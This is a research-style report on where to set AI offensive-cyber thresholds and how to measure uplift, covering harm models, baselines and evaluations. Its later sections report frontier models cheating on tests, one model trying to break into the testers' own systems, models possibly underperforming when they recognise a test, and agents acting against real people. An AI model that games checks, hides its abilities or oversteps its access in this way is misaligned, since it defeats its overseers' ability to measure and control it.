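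Testing a model alone can also miss much of what it adds to a skilled person's work. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Over eight hours, the assisted group found more valid weaknesses and reached more machines, and more of its members got results on the internal network. The same model working alone in the same environment failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. This was a single run with a model chosen partly because it rarely refused such work, so it is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

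A trigger set at only one level would therefore miss some cases. A trigger that fired at any of the three would miss fewer, but in practice it would halt training at whichever level models reached first.

### When many weak attackers outweigh a few strong ones

A simple model of expected harm helps to compare the levels. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four factors:

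H = A × n × p × L

H is the expected loss per year, A the number of capable attackers, n the number of attempts each makes per year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L the loss from each success. The harm an AI model adds is H with the model minus H without it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Attackers (A) | Attempts each (n) | Chance of success (p) | Loss per success (L) | Yearly loss (H) |
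|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attackers without AI | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Weak attackers with a model that helps novices | 30,000 | 10 | 4% | $20,000 | $240 million |
| Strong attackers without AI | 20 | 5 | 20% | $5 million | $100 million |
| Strong attackers with a model that finds zero-days | 30 | 5 | 40% | $5 million | $300 million |
| Criminal groups with a model that runs whole attacks | 200 | 50 | 10% | $5 million | $5 billion |

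In this example, a strong attacker's success does 250 times as much harm as a weak attacker's, so the weak group does more total harm only if it succeeds more than 250 times as often. Without AI, the weak group succeeds 1,000 times and the strong group 20 times. That ratio is 50 to one, so the strong group does more harm. If AI helps only the weak group, its successes rise to 12,000. The ratio becomes 600 to one, and the weak group does more harm.

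The result reverses if one in a hundred of the strong group's successes shuts down a power grid and costs $20 billion. The average loss per success would rise from $5 million to about $205 million, and the strong group's yearly total without AI would rise to $4.1 billion. Weak attackers would then need more than 10,000 successes to match the losses from one by the strong group. Someone who worries mainly about rare disasters, on which nobody has good data, will therefore want the trigger at the zero-day or end-to-end level, while someone who worries about the steady total of fraud and extortion has reason to set it at the novice level.

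The large figure in the last row depends mainly on the 50 attempts per group, and researchers disagree about whether AI would increase attempts that much. In Murray and colleagues' results, the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest source of added harm, because of limits such as infrastructure and the risk of arrest. Anterola and colleagues think that under full autonomy the volume of attacks might depend on the AI's ability rather than on the number of attackers.

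A model that helps at every stage of an intrusion can add more risk than one that perfects a single stage, because an intrusion fails if any necessary stage fails. If an attack has five stages, each with a 60% chance of success (also invented figures), it succeeds about 8% of the time. A model that makes one stage certain, say by supplying a perfect exploit, raises this to 13%. A model that raises every stage to 90% brings it to 59%.

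Published estimates with real-world inputs are still rough. Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and estimated that AI as of autumn 2025 increased expected losses in seven of them. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, and no single factor drove the results across scenarios. Most of the estimates came from a language model role-playing various experts. Human experts also assessed one of the scenarios, and they expected a much larger increase than the language model did.

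Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in losses, with 73% of it from the two least skilled classes of attacker. This supports a trigger at the novice level, but the team set the inputs itself, describes the dominance of unskilled attackers as a modelling choice, and left out the benefits to defenders. Without the unskilled attackers, the estimate would still be $18 billion a year. Established methods for quantifying cyber risk offer limited help because their designers assumed human attackers whose abilities change slowly (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

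### Five words that decide disputes

Even people who agree on a level may disagree about whether a particular model has reached it. Five words or phrases in the existing conditions are likely to cause most of these disagreements.

"Serious" doesn't specify whether small losses should be counted together. A single attack that cost a company $1 billion would be serious on any reading. If a model stole $5,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total would be the same, but a rule applied to each incident separately would count only minor thefts.

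The Hugging Face breach is a borderline case for "hardened". The company was running live systems, and its staff detected and contained the intrusion, which suggests that they were competent and the defences were up to date. But an ordinary company's network has not had the years of specialist work that go into a leading browser. If Hugging Face was hardened, OpenAI's models had arguably met part of the end-to-end condition by July. Yet in August OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High, not Critical. Meta's phrase "fully patched, MFA-protected" (MFA means that logging in takes more than a password) is narrower, but an inspector could check it.

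Whether Astra could exploit "many" systems depends on how one counts them. Besides the browser and the operating system in OpenAI's expert tests, it used two zero-days during a test on V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. That makes two or three products, but an enormous number of machines run them. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold without saying whether it counted products or machines.

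"Without human intervention" is just as ambiguous. In RAND's later experiment, a person stepped in only when a process froze. Restarting a frozen program takes no hacking skill, so most people would probably still call the attack autonomous, though it doesn't meet the phrase's literal meaning. Yu and colleagues sorted 1,131 human interventions by purpose, including approving an action, choosing the next step and correcting an error. A rule could use similar categories. It could ignore approvals and restarts but treat a model as dependent on people if someone had to choose its next step or correct its mistakes.

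"Critical" can describe the level a model has reached, the severity of a flaw or the importance of a system. A system's importance can be judged by its sector or by what happens when it fails. The US government's list of critical infrastructure includes commercial facilities, so a shopping centre's payment system would qualify by sector, although its failure would endanger nobody. Judging by the effects of failure would exclude most shopping-centre systems but include a hospital's drug-dispensing software.

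### Where critics would move the line

Jackson and colleagues think that company thresholds focus too much on novel and extreme attacks. They fear that this focus would miss gradual improvements in common techniques, which could still shift the balance between attack and defence. In effect, they think the thresholds are too high, or at least too narrow. They also criticize the thresholds for using vague qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "significant", and for not saying whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested a more measurable standard, under which a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. The company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

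They would also replace yes-or-no thresholds with probabilities that change as evidence arrives. That would improve risk measurement, but it suits a halt less well because a developer either continues a training run or stops it. Someone would still have to choose the probability at which to stop.

An extra condition can raise a threshold without changing its wording. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts said in February 2026 that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards against misaligned behaviour to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cyber. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. By July, the models in the Hugging Face incident had reportedly operated on their own for days.

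The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the Critical threshold very high but also gives a reason not to set it much lower. It considered cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models offered through an online service, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. That reasoning does not apply to open-weight or stolen models, or to unreleased models such as the more capable of the two that broke into Hugging Face.

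Anterola and colleagues think the differences between companies matter as much as how high any one threshold is set. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview appeared in the same month. OpenAI's policy required safeguards for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing for Mythos Preview, which did better on the simulated network. Anthropic chose to restrict access anyway. The team wants a common minimum that would have applied to both models.

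Whether a threshold is too high or too low depends on how much risk is acceptable, and companies rarely say how much they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate.

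## Existing hacking tools as the baseline

Attackers were breaking into computers long before language models existed, often with free software. A model that only repeats what this software does adds little danger, even if it scores well on tests. To judge what a model contributes, evaluators need a baseline of what attackers can already do without it. Marginal uplift is the difference between results with and without the model. Evaluators can measure it as a higher success rate, a shorter time or a lower cost.

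### What the conventional tools do

A fuzzer feeds a program large amounts of malformed input and checks for crashes. The common coverage-guided design records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, alters them slightly and tries again. Someone must still work out whether an attacker could use a crash. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have missed the Log4j flaw, because the dangerous feature worked as designed. Fuzzers also work poorly on programs that accept only structured input, because these programs reject nearly everything a fuzzer sends. According to *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), human experts have traditionally supplied the structured inputs, the understanding of the program and the strategy.

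A static analyser checks code without running it, using rules that describe known kinds of mistake, such as letting text from a user reach a sensitive command unchecked. Someone has to write those rules, so analysers miss unfamiliar flaws, and they also raise many false alarms. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 AI-written code samples and compared their verdicts with those of two popular analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep rated 60% of the samples secure, almost the same as the true share of 61%, but only 65% of its reports on individual samples were right, compared with 61% of CodeQL's.

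Vulnerability scanners identify the software on running machines and compare it with a database of disclosed flaws and unsafe settings, so they find N-days but rarely zero-days. They also miss many flaws that people can find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals test a university network of about 8,000 machines, which the university already checked every month with a commercial scanner. Working about ten hours each, the professionals found 49 distinct vulnerabilities between them, and every one of them found at least one that gave system or administrator access.

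Penetration-testing frameworks such as Metasploit package ready-made exploits for known flaws with the code that runs after a break-in. The user picks an exploit, enters a target and launches the exploit against it. The user must also decide which target is worth attacking and what to do once inside. In the university study, the weaker professionals relied too heavily on automated tools and missed opportunities because they did not check the output.

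Attackers with money can buy what these tools lack. Brokers buy zero-days from researchers and resell them, often to governments, while spyware companies sell a full service that includes exploits, surveillance software and technical support. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit. These figures give a rough price for the scarcest skills, though they are offers to sellers rather than recorded sales. A purchased exploit may also stay useful for a long time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Models that rediscovered them cheaply would probably shorten an exploit's useful life and lower its price.

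### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Fully automated hacking is also older than language models. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them on their rivals' machines and patch their own copies without human help. The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers. Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for the values that lead to a chosen point in the code.

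The contest was much easier than real hacking. The organisers wrote the programs specially for it and ran them on a stripped-down operating system with seven basic functions, compared with hundreds in Linux. Mayhem then competed against human teams in a hacking competition at the DEF CON conference and finished last.

In 2016, a harmless contest machine would have set off a trigger worded as "finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help". OpenAI's zero-day condition avoids this by requiring exploits against hardened, real-world critical systems. The type of target therefore matters as much as autonomy in distinguishing a dangerous model from a contest machine. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge moved closer to real conditions by placing flaws in genuine open-source projects.

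### Models and older tools on the same targets

Static analysers provide the clearest comparison. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested several tools on 110 known flaws in C and C++ software. Two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, found 66 and 65 with internet search switched off. The static analyser CodeQL found 15, while Semgrep and a third analyser found none. About a third of the agents' warnings were correct, compared with 15 of CodeQL's 1,131. The flaws were public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

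Much of CodeQL's disadvantage came from its setup. Its default configuration omitted many of the functions that particular projects use to reserve and release memory. When Li and colleagues supplied a complete list for the 50 memory-leak flaws, CodeQL's total rose from 3 to 28 and Claude Code's from 40 to 48, which cut Claude Code's lead from 37 flaws to 20. An evaluator who compares a model with a badly configured tool will exaggerate the model's uplift.

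The same caution applies to a smaller test, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026). The language-model method found the known flaws in three of four website plugins. Semgrep found none, but the test used its free edition with standard rules.

Comparisons with vulnerability scanners can be lopsided too. Scanners exist mainly to detect flaws, so outdoing them at exploitation is not much of an achievement. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of N-days and scanners exploited none. The experiment used only 15 flaws and gave the agent a public description of each. Without the descriptions, the agent's success rate fell to 7%.

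Researchers more often combine models with fuzzers than compare the two. In *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a team of AI agents directed a fuzzer and found 41 unknown flaws, 26 of them since confirmed, in 19 projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzzes continuously. Years of ordinary fuzzing had evidently missed these flaws, but the result doesn't show how many of them further fuzzing without the agents would have found.

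For skilled people, the best measurement of uplift is the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which both groups had the same conventional tools. Testers who also had an AI model averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it, an uplift of 9.7 findings per person. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers got results on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 unassisted testers, an uplift of 50 percentage points. However, the highest individual score went to someone working without AI.

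The choice of measure can also reverse a result. The model that never reached the internal network by itself still produced 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester. It would rank above the people using it under a trigger based on the number of flaws found, but below most of them under one based on how far the attacker got.

### The cost of a working exploit

The university study allows a rough comparison of costs. Lin and colleagues paid the ten professionals $2,000 each and also ran two versions of ARTEMIS, their own agent software, on the same network. One version used GPT-5 and the other used a mix of models. The table below combines their figures with the assumptions that a person spends one hour, at $60, checking each reported flaw, and that half of the valid findings lead to a working exploit at no further cost.

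| | Cost of the search | Reported flaws | Valid findings | Search cost per valid finding | Cost per working exploit, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | $20,000 | 71 | 69 | $290 | $703 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $291 | 11 | 6 | $49 | $317 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | $944 | 11 | 9 | $105 | $356 |

The 69 valid findings count a flaw once for each professional who found it. Counting only search costs, the professionals cost almost six times as much as the cheaper version of ARTEMIS. When the cost of checking ARTEMIS's false alarms is included, they cost about twice as much, a difference of $386 per exploit.

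The agents' bills cover 16 hours of work, but Lin and colleagues counted findings only from the first ten, which makes the agents look more expensive than they were. The table also leaves out the cost of the staff who watched the agents throughout, which makes them look cheaper. The university's IT team knew about the test and approved actions it would normally have blocked, so neither side faced a realistic defence.

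These exploits are not comparable with the ones brokers buy for millions. A model that could break a current browser for a few thousand dollars would save its user far more than $386. The saving also depends on whether the attacker already has a research team.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Each released model adds to the tools attackers already have. Lbath and colleagues trace how quickly this happened for vulnerability research. In early 2024, AI systems mostly carried out individual steps that people specified. By mid-2025, agents were finding and proving flaws in real software unaided, and by October 2026 an open-weight model that was free to download could do so with expert-level accuracy. That ability would have put a model far above the baseline in 2024.

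Suppose a trigger fires when a model raises attackers' success rate on a fixed set of targets by at least 10 percentage points over the best available tool. In this invented example, conventional tools succeed 5% of the time, and five successive models succeed 13%, 21%, 29%, 37% and 45% of the time. Each model improves on the previous best by only eight points, so the trigger never fires, although attackers' success rate has risen ninefold. The second model would have triggered it if the baseline had stayed at 5%. A developer could also make each step smaller by releasing models more often.

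*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also warns that each model can look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It found that developers were inconsistent about whether their baseline included existing AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open-weight release only against the last one as a "slippery slope."

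Several companies have nevertheless left room for such comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include rival models. Meta's highest threshold applies only if the harmful scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two companies with equally dangerous models could each escape that threshold by pointing to the other's model.

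The companies reason that if a dangerous model is already available, a second one changes little. Williams and colleagues doubt this. Attackers may not know about the first model or may find it hard to use, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. They also point out that no aviation regulator would let a manufacturer relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that US aviation instead uses a fixed limit, which allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours.

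### Absolute thresholds and free tools

An absolute threshold depends only on what a model can do, regardless of what existing tools can do. It stays fixed as other models improve, and testing against it requires no comparison group. But a model may cross it by doing what free tools already do. An agent that merely ran Metasploit against unpatched machines might count as an autonomous attacker under a loosely worded rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks most useful for models that are "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise considers the added risk minimal when an open model only copies abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. However, it says most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with this baseline.

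*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues for measuring how much AI increases the risk of cyberattacks, because they happen with or without AI. It says the increase should be stated as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It does not settle which AI systems belong in the baseline. If developers could include the models they expected from competitors, each could justify its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expected from the others.

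A baseline fixed at a certain date avoids both the upward drift and the penalty for copying old tools. Evaluators could compare every new model with the best conventional tools of 2023, properly configured and used by competent people. Murray and colleagues similarly start by estimating what attackers achieve with little or no AI. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce over time. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used AI tools for that work in the previous year. A control group of such people might be out of practice at working without AI, which would inflate the measured uplift.

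A fixed baseline would also halt a developer whose model was no better than one anybody could download. If the aim is to limit what one company adds to the danger, that is hard to justify, and a current baseline works better. A fixed baseline makes more sense if the halt binds every developer and is meant to stop the whole field at a certain level, because then the total increase since 2023 matters more than any one company's share.

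## How a model's offensive cyber ability is tested

Evaluators have at least seven ways to measure what a model could add to an attacker's tools. Narrow tests are cheap to run and a program can score them, but each covers only a small part of an attack. Realistic tests come closer to measuring the abilities described in the trigger texts, but they can take months to build, and specialists can disagree about what a success means.

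| Test | What goes in | What testers score | Trigger level it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small system with a planted weakness | Whether the model finds a hidden string | Mostly novice |
| Reproduction of a known flaw | Real code, usually with a description of the flaw | Whether the model sets the flaw off | Novice, and skill with N-days |
| Exploit development | A known flaw in real software | How far the model gets towards running its own code | The exploit half of the zero-day level |
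| Simulated network | A goal and a starting position | Steps completed, or the whole attack | End-to-end |
| Controlled study | People with and without a model | The difference between the groups | Novice, or help to experts |
| Expert-led attempt | Current software and a goal | A working attack that experts confirm | Zero-day |
| Tripwire | Current source code of widely used programs | Whether the model runs code on the target | Zero-day |

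### Puzzles and published flaws

A capture-the-flag puzzle hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, where it can be read by exploiting the weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps a collection of short, self-contained tasks that test skills such as attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the institute's 32-step simulated network, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to which model can complete an attack. Sperisen and colleagues think these puzzles may be approaching saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all of them and the scores no longer separate one model from another.

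In a reproduction test, the model receives the code of real software, usually with a description of a published flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. *Are we there yet?*, by the analyst tzafaar, collects test figures from company documents. The largest reproduction test among them is CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% on it, Mythos Preview 83.1% and Mythos 5 83.8%.

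The same three models differ widely in their ability to turn a flaw into an exploit. In a Firefox test where the model is given a crash and must produce a full working exploit, Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8% of the time, Mythos Preview 70.8% and Mythos 5 88.4%. Their CyberGym scores are close, so a trigger based on CyberGym would have barely distinguished between them.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, breaks exploit development into smaller steps. It uses 41 flaws disclosed after 2023 in Chrome's V8 engine. A model earns credit for reproducing the crash, then for reading and writing memory at will, for taking control of the program's flow and finally for running any code. The UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran it on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*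 (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never reached the last step, which the strongest models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. For a trigger, the last step matters more than the overall score, because an attacker can do little with an incomplete exploit. Even a perfect score, which Astra has since achieved, shows only half of what the zero-day level requires, because the model doesn't have to find the flaw.

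### Simulated networks

Evaluators usually test end-to-end attacks on a simulated network, or cyber range. The UK institute's range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and must work through it alone. By the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

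A second network, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial controls, and no model completed it until the spring. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. An earlier version of the same model had failed the institute's test, so a trigger that covered only new models could miss an improvement this large.

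The newest result comes from Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

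The institute considers this a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, and therefore support for OpenAI's Critical rating. That judgment depends on what counts as "hardened". Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though it did not give them login details. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models in effect started as attackers who already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about their ability to move through a network, but weaker evidence about their ability to break into one. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately.

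### People, experts and current software

Controlled studies, such as RAND's trial of novice uplift and the one by Yu and colleagues with experienced testers, take months to recruit for and run, so their models are often out of date by the time results appear. Agents also make clean comparisons harder. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on systems another model had already broken into. Unless testers restore the target after every run, a later participant or model may get credit for earlier work.

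In expert-led tests, a model attacks software that people use today. The security company Irregular runs one called FrontierCyber, with 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Testers don't plant flaws, but they can check whether the model reached a set goal, such as running code on a machine. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and neither solved any in the hardest group. Some challenges need only a known flaw, so the total is not a count of zero-days, or previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra used a new flaw in a common browser to run its own code, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a website's code. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

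Irregular did not see the model successfully attack a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts got the same model to break out of a browser's sandbox. OpenAI rated the model Critical, and the UK institute supported that rating. Even if the three organizations agreed about everything the model did, they could disagree about whether it had reached the Critical threshold.

### A tripwire that should stay at zero

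*Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026), published in July by the security company ZeroPath, describes a test on which the only acceptable score is zero. This makes the test closer to a trigger than to a measuring scale. An agent gets the complete source code of a current release of a program such as OpenSSH, nginx, PostgreSQL or Firefox, but no internet access and no hint that a flaw exists. The agent must make the target machine run code.

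To score, the agent has to make the target run a small program that prints a fresh random value and records its use in a log. The agent then returns the value, and the test software compares it with the log. The agent gets no credit for crashing the target or writing a convincing report, and none for reading the value from a file, because the log would have no matching entry. The exploit must also work, unchanged and without further help from the model, on at least one other realistic version of the same software. If a target fails to start, the run counts as a test fault, not an agent failure.

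This is unusually good evidence for the zero-day level, because the flaw is real and the proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the rule about other versions makes the tripwire less sensitive. An exploit that worked on only one common version of nginx would score zero, even though it could threaten many servers. According to Valentine, a zero means only that particular agents, with a particular time budget, did not get into those targets.

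A success on a single program triggers CatastropheBench's tripwire, whereas OpenAI's zero-day condition requires exploits against "many" systems. The tripwire could therefore fire well before a model became Critical. Irregular has reported a success of the kind that could trigger it, in which GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a widely deployed open-source database and used it to run code on the server, including on the latest release. Irregular doesn't name the database and wasn't using CatastropheBench, but the tripwire's targets include two widely deployed open-source databases. When the tripwire fires, Valentine recommends stopping the model's release and telling the software's maker. A government that wanted to halt training could use the same test, but it would have to write the halt into its own rule.

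### How long a task a model can complete

Several groups convert test scores into a task length. They record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. This length describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works. It is inexact because models fail at some things that people do quickly.

The estimated length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans, has risen steeply. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, measured about six minutes at 50% success for the best models in June 2025, with a doubling roughly every five months. By early 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, had estimated roughly three hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six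 months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 as 5.7 months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times for a new set of 291 tasks.

These two estimates cannot belong to one trend, because eight months of growth at Peters's rate would turn six minutes into about 18, not 180. Most of the remaining tenfold difference probably comes from the method. Peters gave models one attempt at each task, while Lyptus gave them a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Different tasks and human timings may account for some of it. Models would have fallen far short of a one-hour legal threshold under the first method and far exceeded it under the second.

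The AI Security Institute uses the stricter 80% success standard and caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even under the cap. Without the cap, success rates are too high for the institute to estimate that length. The institute's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so a trigger set at a working week of expert time would require new, longer tasks.

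### Why a low score can be wrong

A model can fail a test because the testers didn't bring out what it can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports an extreme case, in which a system found all nine target flaws when it ran inside software that experts had refined for months, but none when it worked autonomously. Critics say the experts supplied most of the skill. That objection is fair if the trigger concerns novices, but weaker if it concerns states and criminal groups, which can build such software themselves. Novices can use the software too once someone publishes it.

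The computing budget also affects a model's score. The institute allows up to 100 million tokens for tests on its networks, forty times its cap for short tasks, and expects that models would do better with more. It says GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Refusals can also lower a score, so the institute switches off a model's cyber safeguards when it wants to measure ability. Outside testers can't always choose their conditions. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selection of their tests, and a government testing a rival's model without permission might have even less access.

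A model might also hold back because it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure measures how often the model suspected a test, not how often it failed one on purpose, and it doesn't come from hacking tests. But a capture-the-flag puzzle is easy to recognise as a test. If a model had a reason to appear weak, its developer could not treat a failed cyber test as proof that the model lacked the ability.

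### Why a high score can be wrong

Published flaws can contaminate a test because their details may end up in a model's training data, and the model may then remember an answer rather than work it out. After Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Such a replacement becomes unreliable in the same way as soon as developers train on newer data. CatastropheBench avoids the problem by using flaws that nobody has published, but this means nobody knows whether a target has one.

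All the frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute checked had tried to cheat on its cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. In one case, the testers had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert. Cheating makes a score useless as a measure of the intended skill. It is also hard to interpret when deciding whether to halt training, because a model that breaks into the marking system has still shown some offensive ability.

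Testing on an undefended network also inflates scores. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a noisy attack scores as well as a quiet one. Irregular tests evasion separately. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on that test, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, while Astra's average success in simulated network attacks and exploitation, the skills that an undefended network does test, rose to 100%.

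Making tests realistic can make them dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave agents internet access in one evaluation because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in August 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its evaluations. A trigger that relied on one public tester would have gone several weeks without results from the highest-risk tests.

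### Repeated attempts and the pass mark

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If a model has a chance p of succeeding in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Chance of success in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
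| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts on The Last Ones suggests a success rate of about 10%. That is far below the threshold of a rule triggered at 50%, yet someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule meant to keep the chance of a break-in below 50% over 50 attempts would need a threshold of about 1.4% per attempt. Scores also depend on the measure used in Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but solved nine of the scenarios at least once.

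The formula applies only if attempts fail by chance. If a model lacks a skill that the attack requires, a thousand attempts may be no better than one. Defenders can also lower the odds. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 30% chance that staff notice and shut the attacker out for good. The model with a 10% success rate then has only a 27% chance of ever getting in, however many attempts it makes. This protects that company, but an attacker willing to target any company can move on to another. The success rate required to pass the test could therefore be higher for a model that might attack a chosen power grid than for one that might attack thousands of small businesses.

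Small samples also leave success rates uncertain. One success in ten attempts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The institute reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones and later three in ten, which is very weak evidence that anything changed. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, so a regulator has no standard method for turning such results into expected harm.

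### Shown, or not ruled out

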